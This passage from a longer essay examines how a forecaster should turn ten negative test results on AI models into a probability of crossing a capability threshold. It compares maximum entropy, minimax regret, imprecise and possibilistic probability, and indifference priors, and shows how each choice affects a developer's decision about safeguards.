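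Under the Brier score, regret is (p − q)², so the midpoint, 0.13, keeps the larger of the two regrets as small as possible. Masterton gets the same number by averaging the permitted chances.

| Stated credence | Worst expected log loss | Worst log-loss regret | Worst expected Brier score | Worst Brier regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.573 | 0.301 | 0.192 | 0.068 |
| 0.13 | 0.634 | 0.139 | 0.209 | 0.017 |
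| 0.10 | 0.677 | 0.105 | 0.218 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.817 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.044 |

Stating 0.26 gives a forecaster the lowest worst-case loss, but almost three times the worst-case log-loss regret of stating 0.10. Should she guard against the worst-case loss or the worst-case regret?

A forecaster's loss is her regret compared with a clairvoyant, who knows the outcome in advance and so has no loss. Regret in the narrower sense compares her with someone who knows the chance of a crossing but not the outcome. If crossings really are chancy, nobody can match the clairvoyant, and minimising worst-case loss means preparing for the case that is hardest for everyone to predict, which need not be the case where she is most wrong about the chance.

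In some situations, total loss is what matters. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression and Kelly gambling. In data compression, log loss corresponds to the length of the coded message, and a sender with a limited number of bits cares about the whole length, even if a perfect code would also have been long. In Kelly gambling, a gambler bets fractions of her wealth to make it grow as fast as possible.

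A forecaster choosing between 0.26 and 0.10 is not usually in that position. If the chance is 0.26, stating 0.10 instead of 0.26 adds 0.10 to her expected log loss. If the chance is 0, it lowers that loss by 0.20. She does better with 0.10 whenever the chance is below about 0.17. The unavoidable part of her loss is the same whichever number she states, so regret, which leaves that part out, is the better guide to choosing a credence.

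The case for regret is stronger if the aim is accuracy. Williamson notes that the loss function can measure how inaccurate a belief is, which would make the minimax result an argument about knowledge, with no reference to bets. But a forecaster who says 0.26 when the chance is 0.26 has made no error about the chance. If inaccuracy means distance from the chance, that forecast should score zero, as it does under regret but not under expected log loss. If accuracy is understood this way, the argument supports 0.10 or 0.13.

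The regret rule isn't neutral either, because it amounts to assuming a particular prior. By the redundancy-capacity theorem, the smallest achievable worst-case regret equals the most that someone could expect to learn about the chance from a single result, under the least convenient prior over the interval. For the interval from 0 to 0.26 under log loss, that prior puts a weight of about 0.62 on a chance of exactly 0 and 0.38 on a chance of exactly 0.26, which nobody would offer as an honest reading of ten noes. The rule also depends on the arbitrary confidence level, giving 0.08 with a 90% bound and 0.14 with a 99% bound.

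One practical reason to prefer 0.26 is that the upper bound might be too low. If the chance is actually 0.5, a forecaster who states 0.26 has an expected log loss of 0.82, compared with 1.20 for one who states 0.10. This advantage matters when models may be improving. However, a forecaster who takes a chance of 0.5 seriously should not have accepted 0.26 as an upper bound. If she widens the interval to run from 0 to 0.5, the most equivocal number is 0.5 and the number with the smallest worst-case log-loss regret is 0.20, so the two rules still give different answers.

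### Caution about risky actions

Williamson has also defended equivocation on the ground that strong beliefs tend to lead to riskier actions than middling ones. Landes and Williamson quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey's example of going to the station, which is in effect a bet that the train will run. Someone who is almost certain that it will run may leave too late to catch a bus if it doesn't, while someone who is almost certain that it won't may cancel the trip. A traveller whose credence is near 1/2 is more likely to check first, or to allow time for the bus.

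Suppose that each risky action has a trigger, the lowest credence in some proposition at which a person would take it. For one yes-or-no event and triggers above 1/2, the argument holds. Say that a developer will skip a safety review if the forecaster is at least 80% confident that the next model will fall short of the threshold. A forecaster who puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 0.26 is only 74% confident that the model will fall short, so the review goes ahead. At 0.13, the forecaster is 87% confident, and the developer skips it. In general, if the most equivocal number in an interval would lead to an action with such a trigger, so would every other number in the interval.

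This breaks down with three outcomes, as Williamson concedes. Suppose the evidence gives the first outcome a probability of 3/4, and a credence of 7/8 is enough to trigger any risky action. The most equivocal distribution gives the other two outcomes 1/8 each. The forecaster then has a credence of 7/8 in "first or second" and also in "first or third", so she takes two risky actions. If she had arbitrarily given the whole remaining 1/4 to the second outcome, she would be certain of "first or second" but have a credence of only 3/4 in "first or third", so she would take only one.

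Perhaps equivocal beliefs are more cautious on average. For a yes-or-no event there are four propositions to consider: that the model crosses, that it does not, that it does one or the other, and that it does both. If a trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a credence reaches it equals the credence itself. The average over the four propositions is

(p + (1 − p) + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2.

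The average number of actions triggered is the same for every p, so a forecaster who is certain of a crossing triggers as many, on average, as one who gives it even odds.

Equivocation has an advantage only if the triggers are high. When they are spread evenly between 1 − ε and 1, with ε at most 1/2, Williamson's comparison gives the average share of actions triggered as

- (1 + 2ε²/3)/4 for the equivocal policy
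- (1 + ε)/4 for the less equivocal one.

The equivocal policy has the smaller share, so it is more cautious. These values follow if the two ends of the permitted interval fall independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the less equivocal forecaster picks one end at random. Her credence reaches a high trigger whenever the end she picked does. The equivocal forecaster's credence reaches it only if both ends do, so ε is squared.

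For triggers between 0.9 and 1, the share of actions set off is about 0.252 for the more equivocal forecaster and 0.275 for the less equivocal one. The shares look similar because both include the action tied to the proposition that the model will either cross or not, which is certain and so always sets off its action. Excluding that action, the less equivocal forecaster sets off fifteen times as many actions as the other.

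That is a substantial difference, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that risky actions require strong beliefs. The second is that acting on a strong belief that something will happen is roughly as risky as acting on a strong belief that it won't. The train example satisfies both reasonably well, but forecasts of dangerous capabilities often do not satisfy the second.

### When the danger is on one side

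The usual worry with capability thresholds is underestimating the model. A developer that is too confident its model falls below a threshold may release it without safeguards, while one that is too confident its model crosses the threshold may spend money on safeguards it didn't need.

When the whole interval is below 1/2, the most equivocal number is the highest one available, so the rule errs on the side of safety. The effect on a developer's behaviour can be large. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the forecaster's credence in a crossing is at least 0.1, and the forecaster uses 95% bounds. If the forecaster adopts the most equivocal number, the developer keeps adding safeguards through 28 consecutive noes. The developer stops after the fourteenth no if the forecaster adopts the midpoint, and after the tenth if the forecaster minimises worst-case log-loss regret.

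When the whole interval is above 1/2, the effect is reversed. Suppose models crossed most similar thresholds in the past, and this record puts the chance between 0.6 and 0.95. The most equivocal number is then 0.6, the lowest in the interval. A developer that would suspend training at a credence of 0.8 carries on, even though the evidence allows a chance of 0.95. The rule always pulls credences towards 1/2, so whether it favours safety depends on which side of 1/2 the evidence falls. It is cautious for the ten-model record only because none of the ten models crossed the threshold.

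One could respond by giving up the rule and reporting the highest permitted chance of any dangerous event, which is 0.26 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. Many decision theorists would object that a credence should express how likely the event is, and that the severity of the possible mistakes should instead determine how high the credence has to be before someone acts.

Suppose that crossing the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of nine units, needless safeguards cause a loss of one, and the right choice causes none. If p is the probability of a crossing, safeguards have the lower expected loss when 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.1. The cutoff would be 0.5 if the two mistakes were equally bad. It already reflects the greater harm of an unguarded crossing, so a forecaster who also inflates her estimate counts that harm twice. If her best estimate is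 0.08, the expected loss is 0.92 with safeguards and 0.72 without them. Reporting 0.26 instead would lead the developer to choose safeguards, despite their higher expected loss.

Keeping the stakes out of the credence also lets people with different worries use the same forecast. Another team at the company might plan to hand its safety research to the next model if that model can do the work. For this team, overestimating the model is the dangerous mistake, and an inflated credence makes it more likely, so no single number can err on the safe side for both teams.

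This reply is right about where stakes belong when a forecaster has a well-supported credence, but it helps less when she has only an interval that includes the dividing line. If the line is at 0.1 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.26, the evidence doesn't settle whether safeguards are worthwhile. Her choice of number will then settle the decision, and she can't get that number from the expected-cost formula, which takes it as an input.

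The developer could instead compare the worst case for each option. If the chance is 0, the expected loss is 1 unit higher with safeguards than without them. If it is 0.26, the expected loss is 9 × 0.26 − 0.74, or 1.60 units, higher without them. The worst-case regret is therefore smaller with safeguards, so the developer adds them. In a firm choice between these two options, the developer using this rule adds safeguards exactly when the midpoint of the interval is above the dividing line, so they would also add them for the interval from 0.6 to 0.95. This rule accounts for the unequal stakes without the forecaster having to inflate the probability.

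The stakes also affect what counts as equivocal. In Grünwald and Dawid's general theory, the entropy for this decision is the smaller of 9p and 1 − p. It is greatest at p = 0.1, where the two options have equal expected losses. For a developer facing these stakes, the most equivocal number between 0 and 0.26 is therefore 0.1, and 0.26 is well above the point where adding safeguards becomes the better option.

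Williamson can set this aside as long as log loss is only a default for people who know nothing about the decisions ahead. Forecasters of capability thresholds usually know a good deal about those decisions. The developer has published what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and everyone involved expects a missed crossing to be worse than a false alarm.

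## Keeping the interval instead of choosing a number

The rules discussed so far give forecasts of 0.26, 0.13 or 0.10 from the same ten noes. A forecaster could report the interval from 0.10 to 0.26 instead of choosing one of them. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents a belief by a set or interval of probabilities. Its supporters regard an exact credence based on thin evidence as false precision. The difficulty is that a developer who has only an interval still has to decide whether to add safeguards.

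### What a single number leaves out

Suppose one forecaster knows nothing about a capability threshold and gives the next model a probability of 1/2 of crossing it. Another has seen 100 comparable models, 50 of which crossed, and also reports 1/2. Readers can't tell from the two reports which forecaster had the data. Bernard notes in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) that the standard Bayesian rules for a yes-or-no event give 1/2 whenever successes and failures are equal, whether there have been no trials or a thousand. An interval method might instead give 0 to 1 for the first forecaster and 0.495 to 0.505 for the second.

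The philosophers Henry Kyburg, Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all defended beliefs of this kind. Kyburg based probabilities on intervals for known frequencies. Elga (2010) quotes the other three, and argues against them, in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Levi thought an exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, and Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce held that someone with incomplete evidence should keep every probability function the evidence does not rule out.

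None of them was complaining about limited brainpower. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A faster computer would not help anyone find the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

Defenders of exact credences can reply that the two forecasters would react differently to new evidence. Under Laplace's rule, one more crossing would raise the first forecaster's credence from 1/2 to 2/3, but the second's only to 0.505. However, a developer who receives only the number 1/2 can't see this difference. The first forecaster also has no evidence for the equal weighting of chances behind Laplace's rule.

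The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise belief to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities and updates them by conditioning, and the interval is the range of the members' answers. Someone with such a belief can be undecided between two options without being indifferent. Suppose the interval for a crossing is 0 to 0.26, and a forecaster can choose between $13 and a ticket that pays $100 if the model crosses. The committee members' valuations of the ticket range from $0 to $26, so she may have no preference. If she were indifferent, raising the cash to $14 would make her prefer it, but she can remain undecided because $14 is also inside the range.

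Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the best-known case in which people seem to think this way. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. But if the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, someone who compares worst cases will make both choices. Her worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 on red and 0 on blue, and 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue". A rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the unknown colours. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than its fame suggests.

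### Walley's interval for ten noes

Walley introduced his main method for small samples, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). For a yes-or-no event, each committee member begins with some credence t in a crossing, and between them the members cover every value of t from 0 to 1. They all hold these starting credences with the same firmness, s. After a crossings in n tests, a member's credence that the next model will cross is

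(a + st)/(n + s),

so the committee's interval runs from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s). Before any tests, it runs from 0 to 1. After ten noes it is [0, 1/11], or 0 to 0.091, if s is 1, and [0, 2/12], or 0 to 0.167, if s is 2.

The parameter s works like a number of unseen extra observations. The top of the interval is the frequency of crossings if all s of them were crossings, and the bottom is the frequency if none were. The interval starts with a width of 1, and it takes s real observations to halve that width.

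The analyst has to choose s, because the data don't determine it. If s is close to 0, ten failures put the whole interval for the eleventh model's chance of success near 0, while a very large s means that ten failures barely narrow the interval. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, which are large enough for the resulting inferences to cover those of several standard Bayesian and frequentist methods. This is a reasonable convention, but choosing 2 instead of 1 almost doubles the upper end of the forecast.

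In return, the method avoids some of the arbitrariness of other methods. If someone splits "does not cross" into "falls just short" and "falls far short", a Bayesian with a flat prior over the three outcomes lowers the probability of a crossing from 1/12 to 1/13, but Walley's interval stays the same. The interval also doesn't depend on the developer's testing plan, unlike the confidence bound. If the eleventh model crosses, the interval with s = 1 becomes [1/12, 2/12] whatever the plan was.

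The upper end of 0.091 is consistent with the 95% bound of 0.26. After ten noes, the most alarmed member of the committee with s = 1 assigns probability (1 − x)^10 to the chance of a crossing being above x. For x = 0.26 that is 5%, so she agrees with the confidence bound. Her credence in a crossing is only 0.091 because she averages over the chances she considers possible, whereas Williamson's forecaster adopts the highest chance that the test does not reject.

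A more serious weakness appears when tests are fallible. Suppose each test has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a real crossing. Ten noes from perfect tests would rule out a chance of 1 that a model crosses, but ten noes from these tests don't. Some of the priors in Walley's set start so close to certainty that every model crosses that ten testing errors remain the more probable explanation. The interval therefore stays at 0 to 1 however many noes arrive. Excluding the most extreme priors, as an earlier version of Walley's model allowed, fixes this, but someone then has to decide which priors are too extreme. This is a practical problem for capability thresholds, because developers admit that some of their noes are uncertain.

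### When the interval includes the cutoff

In the earlier example, a missed crossing carries a loss of nine units and needless safeguards a loss of one, so safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 0.1. If the whole interval is on one side of this cutoff, every committee member recommends the same option, and the developer can follow that recommendation. With s = 1, the interval runs from 0 to 0.091, so they all recommend going without safeguards. With s = 2, the interval extends above 0.1 and the members disagree.

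One response to disagreement is to act only if the whole interval passes the cutoff. The result depends on whether acting means adding safeguards or dropping them. If it means adding them, the developer will not do so before the first test or while the record contains only noes, because the interval still includes 0. If it means dropping them, the developer keeps them until the whole interval is below 0.1, which happens at the tenth no with s = 1 and at the nineteenth with s = 2. The second version suits a developer that wants to rule out danger before relaxing safeguards.

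Levi's own rule is more permissive, allowing any option that is best according to at least one committee member. The decision-maker's other values may then narrow the choice. In the 1980s Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, and separately Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, proposed choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. For the interval from 0 to 0.167, the worst expected loss is 1.5 (9 × 0.167) without safeguards and 1 with them, so a developer following this rule adds them. A developer that minimises worst-case regret would leave them out.

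| Interval after ten noes | If every member must agree | Least bad worst-case loss | Least bad worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.091 (Walley, s = 1) | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 0 to 0.167 (Walley, s = 2) | Undecided | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 0 to 0.26 (95% bound) | Undecided | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Keeping the interval therefore moves the developer's arbitrary choices from the forecast to the decision rule, where the people responsible for the decision can at least see them.

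### Possibility instead of probability

The statistician Ryan Martin developed a method for building a set of beliefs that needs no prior and has a guarantee about errors. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an unbroken run of successes. Since the method treats successes and failures alike, the paper's results for ten successes in ten trials also apply to ten noes, with the probability scale reversed.

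The method gives each value of the chance a score between 0 and 1, called its possibility. This is the probability of getting a record that fits the value no better than the actual record does, assuming the value is correct. After ten cases with no crossing, a chance of 0 has possibility 1. A chance of 0.1 has possibility 0.42, because the actual record would have probability 0.35 and records with three or more crossings, which fit even worse, would add 0.07.

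Whatever the true chance is, the method gives it a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of records, and the same holds for every other level. The chances with possibility above 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set. For ten successes in ten trials, Martin and colleagues get [0.733, 1], which means that after ten trials without a crossing, the interval for the chance of a crossing is 0 to 0.267. This is slightly wider than the one-sided bound because the method also counts records with many crossings as poor fits. This guarantee assumes independent trials with an unchanging chance, so it does not apply if the models are improving.

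Possibilities also combine differently from probabilities, because the possibility that the chance lies in some range is the highest possibility of any value in it, not a sum. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, defends this rule with the false confidence theorem, which Balch, Martin and Ferson proved in 2019. The theorem shows that without real prior information, any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over the unknown will often give high probability to some false claims.

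For example, suppose no model can cross a certain threshold, so the true chance is 0. A forecaster who starts with a flat prior and sees ten noes will be 99% confident that the chance is above 0.001, and she will make this mistake every time. Martin's method gives that claim no positive support, because a chance of 0 fits the record perfectly. A Bayesian could reply that such tiny chances are rare under the flat prior, but that defense depends on the forecaster believing the prior, and she adopted it only because she had nothing better.

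A developer can still get a single number. For each level of possibility, Martin and colleagues find the largest squared error an estimate could have if the true chance were any of those whose possibility exceeds that level. They average these worst cases over all levels and choose the estimate with the smallest average. For ten successes, that estimate lies between Laplace's 0.917 and the 0.955 given by Harold Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice. For ten noes, it is about 0.06. Williamson's forecaster also guards against a worst case, but only at a single confidence level, and she counts her whole loss instead of her distance from the true chance. Those two differences explain why her answer for ten noes is 0.26 instead of 0.06.

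### Does a rational forecaster need exact odds?

Williamson objects that a degree of belief should fix the odds at which someone would take either side of a bet, and an interval does not. Walley answers by giving each side its own price. With an interval of 0 to 0.091, a forecaster would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the model crosses the threshold, would sell one for $9.10 or more, and wouldn't trade at prices in between. This works for a trader, who can decline to bet, but not for a developer, because releasing a model without safeguards is already a bet.

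He also thinks that supporters of intervals confuse knowledge with belief. The forecaster knows that the chance lies between 0 and 0.26, but how strongly she believes that the next model will cross the threshold is a separate matter. The distinction is sound, but it is no reason to withhold the interval, because a developer could not tell from her credence alone how much she knows.

Elga makes the most influential argument for exact credences. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession, with full warning and no new evidence in between. Adapted to the interval from 0 to 0.26, they could be:

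- Bet A loses $85 if the model crosses and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $90 if the model crosses and loses $10 if it does not.

Accepting both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is foolish. A forecaster with an exact credence never refuses both, because A is attractive at any credence below 0.15 and B at any credence above 0.10. But if she keeps an interval, some credences in it make A unattractive and others make B unattractive, so Levi's rule permits her to refuse each bet in turn.

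Elga considers several repairs. The forecaster could value every bet at the midpoint of her interval, but if her evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is strange for it to fix an exact price. She could narrow her interval after refusing A, but then she would change her mind about the model merely because she turned down a bet. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, her prospects from B are the same whether or not she refused A, so she can't be obliged to accept B because she refused A.

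Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also holds that Elga has not made his case.

Under the worst-case rule, she can make a reasonable sequence of choices. She would refuse either bet alone, because each has a negative worst case. But if she has already accepted A, adding B turns a possible expected loss of $11 into a certain gain of $5, so she would accept B. She can foresee that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets without narrowing her interval or binding herself to a plan. Elga's argument works against Levi's permissive rule, but not against this one.

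The debate has practical consequences for people who set priorities under deep uncertainty. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Elga's title, uses his conclusion to dismiss an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. Elga requires each person to have exact credences but allows different people to have different ones on the same evidence. Even if he is right, his argument is no reason to choose 0.26 over 0.06.

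### When learning widens the interval

Looking ahead works less well when news arrives between choices. Suppose a forecaster knows of no tests of a new model, so her interval for the probability that it crossed the threshold is 0 to 1. A colleague who has secretly learned whether it crossed tosses a fair coin where she can't see it. He then tells her only whether "the coin landed heads" and "the model crossed" match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

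Before he speaks, every committee member gives heads a probability of 1/2. Take a member whose credence in a crossing is c. If the colleague reports a match, her credence in heads becomes

(c/2) / (c/2 + (1 − c)/2) = c.

If he reports a mismatch, it becomes 1 − c. Since c can be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the committee's probability from exactly 1/2 to the full interval. Philosophers call this dilation. Before the report, a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected gain of 50 cents. After either report, someone who judges bets by their lowest expected gain over the interval will refuse it, so she would pay a few cents not to hear the report.

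Defenders reply that the interval for heads does not fully represent the belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the same warning about such summaries. The interval omits that, after a match, every member agrees that the coin landed heads if and only if the model crossed. Since the forecaster knows nothing about the model, it is reasonable for her to be equally unsure about the coin. This explains why the interval widens, but it doesn't make paying to avoid free information any more sensible. A safety team should be wary of a decision rule that can make test results unwelcome.

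Intervals are also harder to score. Log loss and the Brier score reward a forecaster for stating her true credence. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) draw on a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no scoring rule does this strictly for imprecise probabilities. A forecasting tournament can invite people to add an interval to their number, but it can't score the intervals so that honesty is always the only best strategy.

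### Sets of priors in AI forecasting

Tom Davidson's model of when artificial general intelligence will arrive combines several priors into one probability. An academic reviewer objected that this discards information about confidence, since a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads. He wanted a set of weighted priors and a rule for making decisions with them. He preferred to multiply each option's expected regret under each prior by that prior's weight, then choose the option whose largest product is smallest.

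Davidson agreed that merging the priors is appropriate only for someone who maximises expected utility, and illustrated the difference with a choice about funding safety research. Funding has a utility of 3 if general intelligence is near and 0 if it is far, while not funding has a utility of 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted priors imply it is far, and one implies it is near. The expected utility is 0.6 with funding and 1 without, so someone maximising expected utility wouldn't fund. But the largest possible regret is 1 with funding and 2 without, so someone following the reviewer's rule would fund.

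That makes the rule look cautious, but its recommendation can change as evidence changes the weights. If the fifth prior's weight fell below half that of the others, the same rule would recommend not funding. The effect is stronger in the ten-model example. Suppose the developer weights each chance by how well it predicts the record and measures regret against the best choice in hindsight. With stakes of nine to one, it would drop its safeguards after only three noes.

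In 2026 a writer raised a broader challenge, arguing that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes depend mostly on the model the forecaster starts with. Astronomers can narrow down the risk of an asteroid impact without seeing one, because routine observations test their shared theory of orbits. Rival accounts of AI risk may predict the same history up to the present and differ only about what comes next. If so, that history doesn't change the odds between them.

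Critics answered that plenty of other evidence, about algorithms, economics and politics, bears on which account is right. The writer replied that more data helps only if the rival accounts predict different data. He proposed that supporters of each account agree in advance on some earlier sign, and on which way each would revise their view if it appeared.

Suppose one forecaster sees the ten noes and thinks that every model has a 0.01 chance of crossing the threshold. Another extrapolates the steadily rising scores from the earlier example and is certain that the eleventh model will cross. The ten noes had a probability of 0.90 under the first view and 1 under the second, so they give little reason to prefer either, yet the forecasts for the eleventh model are 0.01 and 1. The test scores or the eleventh verdict could help decide between the views. This makes a capability threshold easier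 to forecast than a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it. Until then, an interval that covers both views has to run from 0.01 to 1. Walley's interval is much narrower because every prior in his set treats the models as exchangeable.

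## Indifferent over which quantity

To apply the principle of indifference, a forecaster has to choose what to spread belief evenly over. The choice seems easy when a model either crosses a threshold or doesn't. But many forecasts depend on a quantity, such as the computing power a system will need to cross the threshold, and the principle gives different answers depending on how that quantity is measured.

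In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. Someone who is indifferent over edge lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. But the cubes also have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and for the same event, indifference over areas gives 1/4 and indifference over volumes gives 1/8.

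The same thing happens with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a system needs between 10^26 and 10^29 operations to cross a threshold. How likely is it that 10^27 will be enough? If she spreads her belief evenly over the number of operations, the answer is

(10^27 − 10^26) / (10^29 − 10^26) ≈ 0.009.

If she instead uses a log-uniform prior, which gives each factor of ten the same probability, the answer is 1/3. She could also ask how many such systems a developer could train with a total of 10^29 operations. That number is between 1 and 1,000, and it is at least 100 if 10^27 operations are enough for one system. If she gives each number in that range the same probability, the answer is 0.90.

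*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) traces objective Bayesian analysis back to Laplace's use of uniform priors to express ignorance. Each of these three priors is uniform, but over a different quantity. People who know the same facts could therefore give a developer planning a run of 10^27 operations a forecast of 0.9%, 33% or 90%.

### Entropy needs a base measure

Maximising entropy does not settle which quantity to be indifferent over. With no evidence, the maximum entropy principle gives every item on a finite list the same probability, so the forecaster first has to divide the range of compute into bins. If she uses three bins, one for each factor of ten, the lowest bin, which ends at 10^27 operations, gets 1/3. If she uses 999 bins, each 10^26 operations wide, the nine bins below 10^27 together get 9/999, or 0.9%.

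Making the bins narrower does not help, because she still has to decide how densely to pack them in each part of the range. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, took the limit of ever more closely packed points and arrived at

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where p is the forecaster's probability density and m is the density of the points. The function m is the base measure, the reference distribution that fixes what counts as evenly spread.

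Without m, the ranking of distributions by entropy depends on the scale. If the forecaster measures compute in units of 10^26 operations, the uniform prior is flat and has the higher entropy, 6.91 against 5.39 for the log-uniform prior. If she measures it in factors of ten, the log-uniform prior is flat and has the higher entropy, 1.10 against 0.16.

Including m removes this dependence on scale, but now the forecaster has to supply m. Suppose she scales it so that its total is 1. Since log u is never greater than u − 1,

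H = ∫ p log(m/p) dx ≤ ∫ (m − p) dx = 0,

and H reaches 0 only when p equals m. If she has no other constraints, maximising entropy therefore just returns the base measure she started with. Jaynes saw this clearly. He described m as the prior for complete ignorance, and concluded that the old problem of finding such a prior remained. Once she has evidence, the principle tells her how to depart from m as little as possible, but she needs some other reason for choosing m.

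A yes-or-no event has a base measure too, and it normally gives the two outcomes equal weight. This is why Häggström could change the doctor's forecast by changing the list of outcomes. When he splits "healthy" into "susceptible" and "immune", the most equivocal probability of illness falls from 0.4 to 1/3, and by splitting the states further he can move it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. In the ten-model example, listing three ways of falling short would lower the forecast from 0.26 to 0.25, and listing nine would lower it to 0.10. The forecaster can restore 0.26 by giving all the ways of falling short a combined weight of one half, but she then needs a reason to treat crossing or not crossing as the division that matters.

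### What symmetry can fix

Jaynes proposed finding the base measure by asking which changes to a problem leave the forecaster's knowledge the same. He called this indifference between problems rather than between events.

Suppose two forecasters have no idea how much compute a threshold requires, not even roughly. One counts single operations and the other counts in thousands. Since neither knows more than the other, Jaynes would have them use the same function f for the number in their own units. If one forecaster's number is x and the other's is qx, their probabilities agree only if

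f(x) = q f(qx).

Setting x = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so f must be proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform prior. Harold Jeffreys had already recommended 1/x for positive quantities, because raising the quantity to a power doesn't change the prior's form. If the forecasters instead don't know where the scale starts, so that adding a constant makes no difference to them, a similar argument gives a uniform prior.

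A log-uniform prior is an improvement because it gives the same answer to the compute question, 1/3, whether the forecaster considers operations per system or systems per 10^29 operations. Van Fraassen rejects the principle of indifference but accepts that the method succeeds in cases like this.

However, the symmetry does not determine the range. Over all positive numbers, 1/x has an infinite total, so the forecaster needs bounds before she can get any probability from it. If she raises the upper bound from 10^29 to 10^32, the probability that 10^27 operations will be enough falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Someone who can state such bounds also already knows something about the scale, so she is not in the state of ignorance that the argument describes.

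The difficulty is worse when two descriptions differ by more than multiplication and powers. Van Fraassen takes an example from Richard von Mises, in which a glass contains 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each. A log-uniform prior over the water's share of the mixture gives a probability of 0.27 that at least half is water, but a log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5.

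A forecaster of compute can easily have the same problem. Suppose the developer also spends a fixed 10^28 operations on experiments before the final training run, so the total is between 1.01 × 10^28 and 1.1 × 10^29. If she adopts a log-uniform prior over the total, the probability that the training run itself needs at most 10^27 operations is 3.6%, compared with 33% under a log-uniform prior over training compute. Whether training compute or total compute is the better quantity to reason about depends on how AI development works, which she can't determine from any symmetry in her ignorance.

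Van Fraassen reports that Jaynes thought the ambiguity in the wine and water problem remained. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his later textbook, Jaynes still called the task of turning prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

Jeffreys had a more general method, which starts from the planned experiment and needs no symmetry. The prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the results would distinguish nearby values of the unknown quantity. Switching from a quantity θ to another scale φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, as a probability density should be. Two forecasters who use different scales therefore get the same probabilities.

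That solves the cube factory problem, provided there is an experiment. The method gives no prior for the compute a threshold requires until someone specifies what data would bear on it. The prior also changes with the experiment. If a developer will test a fixed number of models, each with the same chance p of crossing, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the forecast after ten noes is 0.045. If the developer will keep testing until a model crosses, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which puts so much weight near p = 0 that ten noes yield no forecast. Van Fraassen quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's verdict that the search for invariant priors offers a range of choices in some problems and no prior free of objections in others.

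### Indifference over sequences, rates and odds

Whether a forecaster can learn from a run of tests depends on which quantity she is indifferent over. In the ten-model example, if she is indifferent over sequences of verdicts, her probability that the next model will cross the threshold is still 1/2 after ten noes. If she is instead indifferent over the underlying chance of crossing, that probability falls to 1/12.

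Häggström shows how badly indifference over sequences can go wrong. He imagines a black-and-white image a million pixels wide and a million high, and gives every possible image the same probability. Each pixel is then black or white with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, so a viewer with this prior is practically certain that the image will look uniformly grey. If three quarters of it turn out to be solid black, she remains just as certain that the last quarter will look grey. Häggström rightly objects to calling this prior unbiased, because it amounts to a very strong opinion that the pixels are unrelated.

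Indifference can also apply to the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the chance itself. Jaynes gives the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. Once one small sample has dissolved in water, a chemist will be nearly sure that the rest would too, but a uniform prior over the chance gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. Jaynes therefore looked for a prior based on symmetry. He imagined a crowd whose members have read conflicting reports and hold every sort of opinion about the chance of success. A new piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the crowd is so confused that its overall spread of opinion stays the same, that spread must be uniform over the logarithm of the odds, which makes the prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success.

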